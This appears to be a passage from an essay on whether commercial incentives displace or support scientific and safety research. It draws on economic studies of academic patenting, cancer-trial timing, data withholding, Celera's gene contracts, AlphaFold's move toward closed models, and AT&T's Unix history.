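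Supporters answer that the law can make a company pay for such harm. In the earlier example, the firm expected to lose $4 million by studying its microbe, even if the government refunded the cost of the study. Suppose instead that the firm pays for the study itself, but a court will make it pay the full $50 million if the microbe ruins the fishery, whether or not it knew of the danger. If the odds of harm are even, selling the microbe without studying it costs the firm $25 million on average. The study costs $1 million, and the even chance of losing $8 million in sales adds an average of $4 million. The firm now wants the study because studying the microbe first costs it only $5 million on average.

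This works only if the fishermen are likely enough to win. If a harmful microbe has less than a one-in-five chance of leading to a successful claim, the firm is again better off not looking. Delayed harm makes a claim harder to prove, and a firm with only $8 million cannot pay $50 million even if the proof is clear.

A regulator can avoid some of these difficulties by requiring the study before the firm may sell anything. But rules do not always produce much research. In 1994, Brooks noted that environmental regulation had not yet led to research on the scale seen in defence and health care, though he saw signs of change.

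The legal reply also weakens the case, because if a company studies external harm in response to a court or regulator, commerce alone did not produce the research. Supporters can still say that the company has the data, staff and money to do it well.

### What the support view predicts

If commercial work supports research, we should see scientists who begin to patent continue to publish basic research, and perhaps publish more of it as they gain money, equipment and new questions. We should also see other researchers using tools that companies developed, including for work with no commercial value. As products spread, total safety research should rise above what public funders would have supported on their own, and grow fastest where customers notice harm or the law makes companies pay for it.

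The hardest test of the claim that commerce supports safety research is harm to outsiders that companies face no legal pressure to reduce. Someone who thinks the claim holds in general should expect research on such harm to grow anyway. A more cautious supporter would expect growth only after the law changes, which a defender of the displacement view could accept too. Both versions of the claim would be weakened if companies' sales rose while their research on hazards shrank, or if companies did the research but kept the results from people who could use them. Brooks thought that trade secrecy already kept many important observations from industrial research in general out of the scientific literature.

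## Do scientists change what they study when results can be sold?

The displacement and support views differ on whether scientists neglect their other research once they start patenting. Economists have tested this mainly in the life sciences, where American universities do most of their patenting.

Surveys of scientists do little to settle whether industry money changes what they study. In a 1986 survey by David Blumenthal and colleagues, 30 percent of academic life scientists with industry funding said they had considered commercial potential when choosing projects, compared with 7 percent of those without such funding. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction*, point out that the money may have changed the scientists' interests, or companies may have funded scientists who already had those interests (industrial selection).

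### What happens after a first patent

To separate the two, Azoulay and colleagues drew a random sample of people with doctorates in fields that contribute to the biotechnology industry. They kept the 3,862 who later worked at American universities or public research institutes, and traced their papers and patents between 1967 and 1999. The 717 scientists with at least one patent wrote roughly one and a half times as many papers as the rest at every career stage.

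Comparing scientists who patent with those who don't makes patenting look more beneficial than it is, because productive scientists are more likely to patent in the first place. Comparing each scientist's work before and after patenting is also misleading. Scientists tend to file for a patent just after an unusually good year, so the years that follow look worse than they should.

Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this by weighting. Suppose 100 scientists have just had a good year and 40 of them patent, while another 100 have not and only 10 of them patent. Suppose also that patenting adds one paper a year, raising output from three papers to four in the first group and from one to two in the second. A plain comparison gives the patenters an average of 3.6 papers a year and the others 1.8, a difference of 1.8 papers when the true effect is one.

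The weighting counts a scientist more heavily the less likely her choice was. A patenter from the second group had a one-in-ten chance of patenting, so she counts as ten people, while a patenter from the first group counts as two and a half. Azoulay and colleagues weight the non-patenters in the same way. The two groups then carry equal weight among both patenters and non-patenters, so the averages become three papers and two papers, which gives the true difference of one paper.

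The study estimated each scientist's chance of patenting in each year from factors such as her recent papers, their topics, her past work with companies and her employer. After scientists began to patent, they published about 52 percent more than otherwise similar scientists who had not, or 29 percent more once the weights were applied. Comparing scientists with their own past gave an increase of 14 percent. Azoulay and colleagues treat 29 and 14 percent as upper and lower limits, and even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that patenting takes time away from publishing.

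An earlier version of *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2009) found no change in the quality of patenting scientists' papers, judged partly by how often other scientists cite the journals they appeared in. The published version reports a weak improvement.

Azoulay and colleagues measured drift in scientists' topics by giving each word in their papers' titles a "patentability" score. A word scored highly if scientists who already held patents used it much more often than scientists who didn't. For example, if "inhibitor" appeared mostly in patenters' titles and "migration" mostly in other scientists' titles, a scientist's score would rise if she moved from studying migration to studying inhibitors. They used the previous year's word scores so that a sudden change in what other people were patenting would not immediately affect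 a scientist's score.

After a first patent, a scientist's patentability score rose by 5.3 percent. Her papers also appeared in journals with slightly more company authors. The share of her papers with a co-author from industry rose by 36 percent, but only from about 7.5 percent to about 10 percent. Co-authorship is also a loose measure of topic, since a scientist can keep studying the same question with a new colleague.

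This study's findings partly support both views. The increase in papers of at least equal quality fits the support view, while the shift toward commercial questions fits the displacement view. A rough calculation favours the support view. If a scientist's output rises from 100 papers to 114, the lower estimate, and the share with an industry co-author rises from 7.5 to 10 percent, then her papers without an industry co-author rise from about 92 to about 103. By this measure, she has added commercial work without doing less of her other work.

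The main weakness is that the weighting works only if the data include everything that influences both patenting and later research, which nobody can test. A biochemist who has privately decided to start a company may file a patent and change topics because of that decision, and nothing in her past papers would reveal it. The topic measure also cannot show whether a scientist follows up a patented discovery for money or because it has opened an interesting question. Azoulay and colleagues expected some of the shift to come from conversations with company researchers, who would introduce academics to intriguing problems.

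They suspected that the largest effects might be on people other than the patenter, such as students who train on projects chosen for their patent potential and then struggle to find academic jobs. They found that scientists who had applied for a patent were 36 percent more likely to leave academia the following year. A study of only those who stay would miss much of how these departures affect a field.

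### Basic research under the Bayh-Dole Act

A scientist can move toward commercial topics and still do basic research, as Pasteur did. Thursby and Thursby (2011), in *Has the Bayh-Dole act compromised basic research?*, asked whether faculty had cut back on basic research now that they could profit from licensing. They studied researchers at eight American universities from 1983 to 1999, when licensing at some research universities grew more than tenfold. They considered whether the Bayh-Dole Act had no effect on what faculty studied, increased basic and applied research together, or drew faculty away from basic research, and they found no support for the last possibility. Matthew Rafferty reached a similar conclusion in a separate study, described in his Pacific Standard article *Campus Research Back to Basics*.

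The third possibility can arise when basic research makes a later invention more valuable, as when knowing how a protein folds may help a scientist invent a drug. A scientist who expects royalties then has a reason to do more of both and take less time off. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, any bonus for product work takes all the hours from a hazard study, but that result holds when the two tasks simply compete for time. In *University Licensing* (2010), Thursby and Thursby argue that licensing may increase basic research. Their argument applies poorly to hazard research, though, because knowing that a product harms outsiders rarely helps anyone sell it.

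The data begin in 1983, after the Bayh-Dole Act had passed, so they cannot show what the same faculty would have done without it. Thursby and Thursby also measured how basic the research was by the journals that published it, according to a Science magazine summary reposted as *Bayh-Dole does not seem to have reduced fundamental research* (2011). This measure would not detect a professor dropping a basic question with no commercial prospects for an equally basic one with good prospects, which is the kind of change the displacement view predicts.

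Academics respond to royalties. *Incentives and Invention in Universities* compares 102 American universities between 1991 and 1999, and reports that those giving scientists a larger share of licence income produced more inventions and earned more from them. The effect was much stronger at private universities. It arose partly because scientists put in more effort and partly because different scientists ended up at different universities. The comparison allows for the universities' size, quality and research funding, but a university that pays generous royalties may also encourage commercial work in other ways.

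### When public money disappears

Scientists who patent usually keep their public grants. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when those grants shrink or end. The study linked records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, and of everyone the grants paid, to patents, publications and tax records.

Promising fields attract money, so comparing well-funded researchers with poorly funded ones would be misleading. Babina and colleagues therefore looked for sudden cuts that had little to do with the science. They found 61 narrow federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in one year, often because of budget trouble elsewhere, and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who had depended on these programmes with 16,700 who had depended on programmes that never had such a cut. The two groups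 looked similar before the cuts.

Afterwards, the affected researchers' federal funding fell by about 28 percent. Private funding rose by 29 percent in fields that received any, but not by enough to fill the gap, and total funding fell by 14 percent. The researchers' output also changed:

- **Publications** fell by about 15 percent. The losses were mostly in basic research, and in papers that other scientists would have cited often.
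- **Patents** roughly doubled, from a low base of about two researchers in every thousand each year. Other inventors cited the extra patents less, and private companies more often owned them.
- **High-tech start-ups** became much rarer. In a typical year about 2.3 researchers in every thousand joined a brand-new technology firm, and the cuts reduced this by about 1.8.

Babina and colleagues think the funding contracts explain the pattern. Federal grants usually let researchers publish their results or build a company on them, while corporate sponsors usually ask for rights over the results. Neither lower productivity from lack of money nor a shift from basic to applied work explains the pattern alone, because the first should have reduced patents too and the second should have increased start-ups.

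The cuts changed both the amount of money and its source, so it is hard to separate the two effects. An earlier version, *The Color of Money*, focused on the federal share of a researcher's funding and found similar effects on patents and start-ups, but a cut that lowers the federal share also leaves the researcher with less money overall. The publication data cover only biomedical journals, and the year-by-year estimates for papers are noisy. The patent result is firmer. Private firms' patents in the same technologies had no matching jump, which counts against a change in the technology itself as the explanation.

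Babina's finding that publications fell is compatible with Azoulay's finding that they rose, because the researchers were in different situations. Azoulay's patenters mostly added commercial work to an established career, while Babina's researchers lost public money and replaced part of it with private money. The support view fits Azoulay's case well. In Babina's, basic research shrank even though companies spent more, much as the displacement view would predict. Babina's study is more relevant to a government deciding whether company money can replace grants.

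### Research that takes years to pay off

None of these studies measured how long a project takes to produce results, and delay may matter more than whether the research is basic. Budish, Roin and Williams tested this with cancer treatments in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2013, published in the American Economic Review in 2015). They suspected that companies avoid treatments whose benefits take a long time to appear, even when patients would value them highly.

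An American patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing. Drug companies file before clinical trials begin, because waiting risks losing the invention to a rival, so each year of trials uses up a year of protection. Budish and colleagues describe two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a treatment for advanced cancer and took three years. The other tested a treatment for early cancer and took 18 years, because patients with early cancer live much longer. A patent filed on the first day of each trial would have had 17 years left at the end of the first and two at the end of the second. A company paid for the first trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the second.

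Society also prefers treatments sooner, so delay alone is no proof that companies are neglecting anything. What matters is whether delay discourages the company *more* than it should. In the simplest version of the model, generic copies wipe out the company's profit once the patent expires. The share of a treatment's useful life that the patent protects is then

1 − *δ*^(20 − *t*),

where *t* is the number of years from patent to first sale, and *δ* is the value today of a benefit that arrives a year from now, allowing for interest and the chance that something better replaces the treatment. If *δ* is 0.95, the patent covers 58 percent of the useful life when trials take three years, and only 10 percent when they take 18. Impatient managers would make the gap wider still. American law gives some drugs back up to five years of lost protection, which helps but doesn't remove the problem.

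To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Each ten-percentage-point increase in five-year survival was associated with about 9 percent fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, and fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

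This pattern could have innocent explanations. Dying patients may want new drugs more urgently, or early cancers may be harder to treat with drugs. We can check these explanations by looking at blood cancers, because the American drug regulator accepts measures such as blood cell counts as evidence that a drug works against leukaemia and lymphoma. These measures are *surrogate endpoints*, early signs that stand in for the outcome that matters, here survival. They allow companies to finish a trial quickly even when patients live for many years.

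Blood cancers with longer survival times did not have fewer trials. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This pattern fits what we would expect if trial length was the obstacle. Easier science could also explain it, but only if the science were easier just for the blood cancers whose patients live longest, which would be a strange coincidence.

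Budish and colleagues then compared private trials with public ones. For every ten-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent and the number of privately funded trials by about 13 percent. So government funders also avoid slow research, though less than companies do. Of about 120 trials that ran for more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were public. All six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. However, the sponsor was missing for about half of all trials. And if public funders deliberately fill gaps that companies leave, the comparison shows which research companies avoid, but not what government would have funded if companies were absent.

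Budish and colleagues estimate that if other cancers had allowed trials as quick as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 per year of life, that gain is worth $89 billion, with a plausible range of $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate includes the ordinary benefit of getting answers sooner, so it overstates the harm done by companies' incentives alone. Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that the result did not mean firms were "doing anything wrong", given the incentives they face.

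*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* (2018) argues that its data contradict Budish and colleagues' finding, because companies mostly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of these cancers often survive for years. The objection is weak because these cancers are very common and so have large markets, and because Budish and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared early and late stages of a single cancer. Later evidence also fits their account. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* (2022) reports that industry funded 75 percent of the trials it reviewed, and that two thirds of all the trials were for palliative treatment, which does not aim at a cure.

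Relying on surrogate endpoints can also be dangerous. Irregular heartbeats were used as a surrogate, and the drugs that suppressed them killed people. *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism* (2023) warns that most surrogates in cancer research have not been validated as predictors of survival or quality of life. Budish and colleagues accept that a bad surrogate could lead to more research without benefiting patients, but they think the blood-cancer measures were sound because survival improved along with the number of trials. Checking a surrogate can also take a long time. The Framingham Heart Study, which established that blood pressure and cholesterol predict heart disease, followed people for decades at public expense.

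### How closely cancer trials resemble safety research

These trials are the closest measured parallel to long-term safety research, because in both cases a funder must wait years for a result that may never earn much. The parallel is weaker in that someone will pay for a cancer treatment once it exists, while research on external harm often has no buyer, however quickly it finishes. Budish and colleagues mention a closer case in passing. No company would run an expensive trial to test whether a particular pattern of exercise prevents heart disease, because anyone could exercise that way for free. They did not measure how much research of this kind goes undone.

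The patent clock may not matter for AI companies either. In their model, the patent clock makes no difference in an industry where products are hard to copy even without a patent, although impatient managers would still neglect slow work. A company that keeps its AI model private may have such a product. Regulators also require drug companies to show a benefit before selling, so a longer trial delays sales. A company that is free to release a product before anyone has finished studying its hazards loses no sales by skipping the slow study. Researchers can check whether a blood count predicts survival, but those who study a harm that has not yet happened have no outcome to check an early warning sign against.

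Scientists who begin to patent rarely publish less, and little evidence suggests that they abandon basic research as long as public funding continues. But what they study can shift, modestly after a patent and more strongly when private funding replaces public grants. Work that takes many years to produce benefits is the most clearly neglected. None of these studies counted research on hazards separately, so how far it follows the same pattern can only be inferred.

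## Do commercial interests close off biology's tools and findings?

A scientist who keeps studying the same topic after filing a patent may still stop sharing her work. Proponents of the displacement view expect commercial interests to make this more common, while supporters of commercial work reply that a patent makes publishing safer.

A biologist who has engineered a mouse that develops cancer easily can hold back the paper for a year, or publish on time but ignore requests from laboratories that want the mouse. She and her university can patent it and set terms for anyone who uses it. She can also publish the result but leave out a step that others would need to repeat it. Biologists do all of these things, and some of them slow research far more than others.

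### Delayed papers and refused requests

In 1997 David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of 2,167 life scientists at American universities with large federal health grants. About a fifth of them, 410 people, had delayed a publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Some wanted time to file a patent, and others wanted to protect a lead over rivals. According to slides by Krimsky (2018), 28 percent of the 410, or about 5 percent of all respondents, had done it to delay undesired results. This is the closest these surveys come to measuring suppressed findings about hazards, though a result can also be undesired because it shows that a drug doesn't work.

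Research contracts often let companies delay publication. *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) cites a National Institutes of Health (NIH) review of research relationships between universities and companies, which found that the company could delay publication for more than six months in a fifth of them. A shorter delay allows time to apply for a patent, since in most countries an inventor who publishes first loses the right to one. Campbell and Bendavid also surveyed the university officials who handle patents and licences, whom some scientists regard as obstacles to sharing. Of the 79 who replied, nearly all thought academics should share freely with one another after publication, but about 70 percent did not think they should before publication.

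Scientists do not always share information, data or materials behind their papers, even after publication. In a 2002 study, Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,849 geneticists and other life scientists at 100 universities. Among geneticists who had asked other academics for such information, data or materials after publication, 47 percent had been refused at least once in three years, although academics had refused only 10 percent of all such requests. These figures are compatible because a scientist who makes six requests, each with a 10 percent chance of refusal, has a 47 percent chance of being refused at least once.

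Refusals were occasional, but 28 percent of geneticists said that one had left them unable to confirm published research. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports that about 23 percent of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences had asked for something related to a published paper and been refused.

Scientists gave mostly noncommercial reasons for withholding. Of the geneticists who admitted withholding something, 80 percent said it took too much effort to produce, 64 percent said they were protecting a junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 percent said they were protecting their own. Secrecy of this kind is much older than the Bayh-Dole Act. *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) mentions that Galileo limited access to his telescope so that nobody would beat him to the next discovery. The priority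 rule still gives scientists a reason to hold on to data and materials that could produce their next paper.

Commerce adds to the problem. Blumenthal and colleagues later surveyed more than 1,800 life scientists, and 44 percent of geneticists and 32 percent of the others reported withholding data. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* notes that those who withheld data were more likely to have industry ties other than research funding. This may be partly because scientists with valuable results attract both companies and requests to share. But when Cohen and Walsh controlled for the number of requests and competing laboratories, scientists with a history of commercial activity still refused more often. Scientists with more competitors also refused more often.

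Cohen and Walsh also report that 7 percent of academic biomedical researchers had delayed a paper by more than a month in the previous two years to protect a discovery's commercial value. Four percent had decided at least once not to publish a result for that reason. This is more worrying than a delay because other scientists may never learn that the result exists.

### Why patents rarely stop academic research

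Cohen, Walsh and a colleague tested whether patents impede research by surveying 414 biomedical researchers at universities, government laboratories and non-profit institutes. Only about 1 percent had delayed a project because of somebody else's patent, and none had abandoned a project for that reason. Many economists and lawyers had expected patents to do most of the harm. They feared an "anticommons", in which a researcher needs permission from so many owners that the work becomes impractical.

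Materials caused far more trouble. Nineteen percent of recent requests for them had failed, and at least 8 percent of the researchers had a project delayed as a result. About one in nine researchers abandoned a project each year because someone would not supply materials or information. Researchers were as likely to get patented materials as unpatented ones.

Cohen and Walsh explain this by the difference between having a legal right to exclude people and being able to do so in practice. The owner of a patent on a laboratory method first has to find out that someone is using it. Suing would be expensive, would probably bring in only a small royalty on an experiment already finished, and might lead a court to cancel the patent. The owner may also want the other scientist's help one day. But the owner of a mouse can keep it from other laboratories by ignoring their requests.

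Academics make patents harder to enforce by ignoring them. Only 5 percent regularly checked whether a patent covered something they were using. The important exception is a gene patent that covers a diagnostic test, because a hospital laboratory offering the test to patients is easy to find and may be taking the patent owner's customers.

A survey of current projects can miss research that patents discouraged from the start, so Cohen and Walsh's team also asked about the last project each scientist had seriously considered but not pursued. Sixty-two percent cited lack of funding as a reason, 29 percent too many competitors, 10 percent the terms for getting materials or other research inputs, and 3 percent patents. Patents might still have kept scientists from considering some ideas at all.

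### What changed when restrictions began or ended

Economists have looked for such hidden effects by following discoveries whose legal status changed. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, studied 340 articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999. Just under half described discoveries that were later patented in the United States, on average about three years after publication. Other scientists could therefore read about and build on these discoveries for some time before anyone held a patent on them.

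Murray and Stern compared citations before and after the patent, using the unpatented articles to show how citations normally change as a paper ages. After the patent, citations fell 9 to 17 percent below the expected level. The published version, Murray and Stern (2007), reports a fall of roughly 10 to 20 percent. The gap widened over time. This suggests that patents discouraged some follow-on research, but a laboratory that suspects it is infringing a patent might do the work and avoid citing the paper. Researchers might also lose interest in discoveries worth patenting sooner than in others.

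Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found a larger effect for a different kind of restriction, the contracts that the private company Celera used to control human gene data. Celera published a draft genome in 2001, and its contracts covered the genes that its rival, the publicly funded Human Genome Project, had not yet sequenced. The public project had to post its data online within 24 hours. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them in non-commercial research, but nobody could pass them on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although everyone knew that the genes would be free by 2003.

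Celera controlled 1,682 genes in this way, about 6 percent of the total. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of them, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3 percent of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical importance, rather than because of contracts.

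Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. How much scientists had written about a gene before 2001 did not predict which year it became free, so the order was close to random. Research picked up when a gene became free. The genes Celera held for the extra year soon attracted as many new papers each year as the rest, but knowledge of their functions stayed about a year behind. Across her methods, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

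This is surprising, since Celera and a company with a promising test would both have gained from a deal. Williams suggests that the timing of negotiations was part of the problem. Suppose a test would earn $5 million and cost $3 million to develop. If the developer negotiates before spending anything, it can walk away from any deal that leaves it less than $3 million. Once it has spent the money, it would rather accept $2.5 million than nothing, and Celera can demand the other half. The developer would then lose $500,000 overall, so if it expects this, it won't start developing the test. Celera seems to have negotiated most of its licences after the research, when developers were in this weak position.

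Celera's presence may still have done more good than harm. After Celera announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. Finishing the whole genome two years earlier could easily outweigh a loss on 6 percent of the genes. Williams does not estimate the overall effect. She suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum and put its genes in the public domain, which would have rewarded the company without restricting anyone.

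Celera also applied for patents on its genes, but most of these applications failed. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, examined gene patents separately by comparing the genes in successful and unsuccessful applications. They found that patented genes had already looked more valuable before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison could hide any harm from the patents. After accounting for this in two ways, they found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or products.

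Engineered mice are the other main test case. In the early 1980s, Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart at Harvard created the OncoMouse, a mouse highly prone to cancer. They published the work in 1984, and a patent followed in 1988. The chemical company DuPont, which held the exclusive licence, demanded rights over discoveries that other scientists made with the mouse and wanted to review their papers. In the late 1990s, the NIH made agreements that gave academics easier access to the OncoMouse and certain other engineered mice.

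*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) linked individual mice to the papers that described them, and compared mice covered by the agreements with others. Williams cites an early draft in which papers on the newly opened mice gained 20 to 40 percent more citations than papers on the others. The published version, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016), adds that new researchers entered the field and explored a wider range of questions. We would expect this from Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein's model of universities and firms, since scientists who choose their own projects will try some that a manager would reject.

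The agreements did not reduce the number of new engineered mice either. This counts against the fear that scientists will stop making tools if others can use them freely. However, academics who make mice work largely for credit, and a company that depended on licence fees might have reacted differently.

### Why the results differ

The large effects appeared where an owner had both a legal right and control over access. Researchers who wanted Celera's data had to accept its contract first. A laboratory that wanted an engineered mouse usually had to get it from someone who already had one, which helped DuPont enforce its terms. A patent on a gene sequence that anyone can download gives the owner much less control, because academics can ignore the patent and usually do.

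This explanation fits Murray and Stern's result less well, since they found a modest effect from patents alone. Cohen and Walsh point out that the articles in that study came from a journal whose authors work close to the market, where owners are more likely to enforce their patents. Many of the discoveries were also probably methods or materials that scientists needed to use, rather than sequences they could look up. Neither explanation has been tested well enough to rule out a problem with the citation measure.

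The evidence gives the displacement view some support, but it supports concerns about contracts and refusals to share more than the usual complaint about patents. It also suggests a reason to prefer patents to secrecy, since academics can often use a patented invention anyway but can't use a method its owner never describes.

### AlphaFold's move from open code to private models

Withheld methods matter especially when the research tool is an AI model. Its developer can publish results without releasing the program that produced them, and outsiders may have little idea how to rebuild it. The AlphaFold programs show how a developer's openness can change as a tool gains commercial value.

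DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, published AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. The program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, which can take months to determine by experiment. It was trained mainly on the public databank of protein structures that Stein used to study races between scientists. DeepMind released the program and the trained model, and helped build a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. It did not release the code for training the model, so an academic group built OpenFold, a version that others could retrain.

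Later in 2021 Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs to discover drugs with AI. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic published in *Nature* in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. This made it much more useful to a drug company. The paper described the method but this time did not include the code. Scientists could use a website instead, but it limited their daily predictions, offered only a short list of small molecules and barred commercial use.

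DeepMind said it had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*, which normally expects authors to share code. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and began giving the trained model to academics who applied for it. This is unusually clear evidence that commercial interests reduced disclosure, because DeepMind had shared more three years earlier and gave a commercial reason for the change.

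Open replacements arrived quickly. In the same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which had similar accuracy and which anyone, including companies, could use and modify. In June 2025 they and the drug company Recursion released Boltz-2, which also estimates how tightly a drug binds to its target. In October 2025 the OpenFold group released a preview of OpenFold3, which companies may also use.

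Drug companies help pay for OpenFold because they could not use AlphaFold 3 in their own work, and sharing the cost of an open model is cheaper than each building a private one. Commercial demand helped create an open alternative to a tool that another company had closed for commercial reasons, much as we would expect if the support view is right.

Isomorphic has meanwhile become less open. In February 2026 it described a drug design system that was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test involving proteins unlike those in the training data. The company published results but did not release the model or explain the method in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

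Rivals may take longer to match this system. Boltz's developers could start from AlphaFold 3's published method and from structures that scientists had deposited in a public databank over decades. If Isomorphic's lead comes from private data or undisclosed methods, an open group would have to pay for new experiments or discover the methods itself. Celera's control ended after two years because a public project already had the money to sequence the same genes. Academics got easier access to DuPont's mice only after the NIH negotiated for it.

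An open replacement also helps some researchers more than others. A biologist who needs the shape of a protein may be able to use Boltz just as well as AlphaFold. But a researcher checking whether Isomorphic's system makes a dangerous kind of error would learn little from testing Boltz, because the two systems may fail in different ways.

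## How computing research moved from shared tools to products

Technology companies were sharing research and later restricting it long before AlphaFold. In the 1970s AT&T, the American telephone company, licensed the source code of its Unix operating system to universities for a small fee, and in the 1980s it turned Unix into a commercial product. Other companies later did much the same with machine learning, publishing freely in the 2010s and withholding more once language models began to earn money.

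### The settlement that opened Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for keeping competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license its patents. The government wanted to split off Western Electric, the subsidiary that made the equipment. The Department of Defense thought the company vital to national defence and lobbied hard against a split. In 1956 the government and AT&T settled through a consent decree, which let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

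*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses the decree to measure what happens when a dominant company loses control of its patents. The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. Most came from Bell Labs, AT&T's research subsidiary, where scientists had invented the transistor and the solar cell. More than half had their main use outside telecommunications, because Bell Labs had worked for the military during the war and did a lot of basic research.

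Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited Bell's 17 percent more often, or about 1,000 extra times. Start-ups and lone inventors increased their citations by 32 percent, and large, old companies by about 6 percent. The overall figure is close to Murray and Stern's estimate for patents in biology. Citations are an imperfect measure here too, since inventors may cite a patent more readily once nobody can sue over it. But that could not explain why total patenting also rose by 25 percent in the fields where Bell's patents became free, compared with similar fields. In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies and again found a lasting increase.

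In both versions, the increase appeared only outside telecommunications, the industry targeted by the government's lawsuit. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A start-up could use Bell's telephone patents for free but had almost no one to sell to. Free patents were much more useful in electronics, where AT&T did not control the customers. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, credited the lawsuit with letting the independent semiconductor industry "really get started".

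The decree that opened Bell's tools to outsiders also changed what Bell's own scientists studied. AT&T could no longer enter other industries, so it moved its research toward telecommunications. This was research drift caused by limits on what the company could sell.

AT&T could afford to give its patents away. Regulators let it charge telephone customers enough to earn a set return on its investments, and Watzinger and colleagues think this is why its own follow-on patenting fell only a little. A federal investigation in 1934 found that AT&T used fewer than half of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

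### Unix and the Lisp machines

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing Unix at Bell Labs in 1969. Because the decree kept AT&T out of the computer business, the company could not market Unix as an ordinary product. It licensed the system cheaply to universities, with the source code (the text that programmers write and can change) but without support. Users had to fix faults themselves, and they shared their fixes. The University of California, Berkeley, collected many of these improvements, added its own, and from 1978 distributed them to other licence holders.

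AT&T began to tighten its terms while the decree was still in force. Its licence for the 1979 version of Unix barred universities from using the source code in their courses. In 1984, under a new settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and became free to sell computers and software. It then marketed Unix commercially and charged much more for the source code.

Programmers at Berkeley responded by replacing AT&T's code with their own, and in 1991 they released a nearly complete system that anyone could use. An AT&T subsidiary sued a company that was selling a version of it, and then sued the university. The parties settled in 1994, and Berkeley removed three of roughly 18,000 files and made small changes to some others, so nearly everything in the disputed release had been safe to share. But the lawsuit had left users unsure of their rights for about two years, which probably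 helped Linux, a rival free system.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the change came through hiring rather than a court decree. Researchers at its AI laboratory had built computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Around 1980 they split and started two competing companies, Lisp Machines Inc. and Symbolics. Symbolics hired most of the laboratory's best programmers. In 1982 Symbolics told MIT that the laboratory could use the company's improvements to the shared software but could no longer pass them on, which cut Lisp Machines Inc. off from them.

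Richard Stallman, one of the few programmers who stayed, spent much of the next two years writing his own versions of Symbolics' improvements so that the other company could have them. In 1983 he announced GNU, a project to write a free replacement for Unix. He later wrote a licence that lets anyone use and change a program, but requires people who distribute a changed version to share its source code on the same terms. The licence uses copyright law to enforce a norm similar to Merton's norm of common ownership, which relied on scientists' disapproval of secrecy.

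### Why large companies did less science

AT&T's laboratory was unusual even among large companies, but other companies were also cutting back on research. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) followed American companies from 1980 to 2006 and found that company scientists in a range of industries published less over time. Investors also came to place less value on a company's scientific research, while the value they placed on its patents held steady. Secrecy could explain some of the drop in papers, but the paper argues that changes in publishing habits explain it poorly. It also argues that science had not become less useful for invention. It links the decline to foreign competition and to companies concentrating on fewer lines of business.

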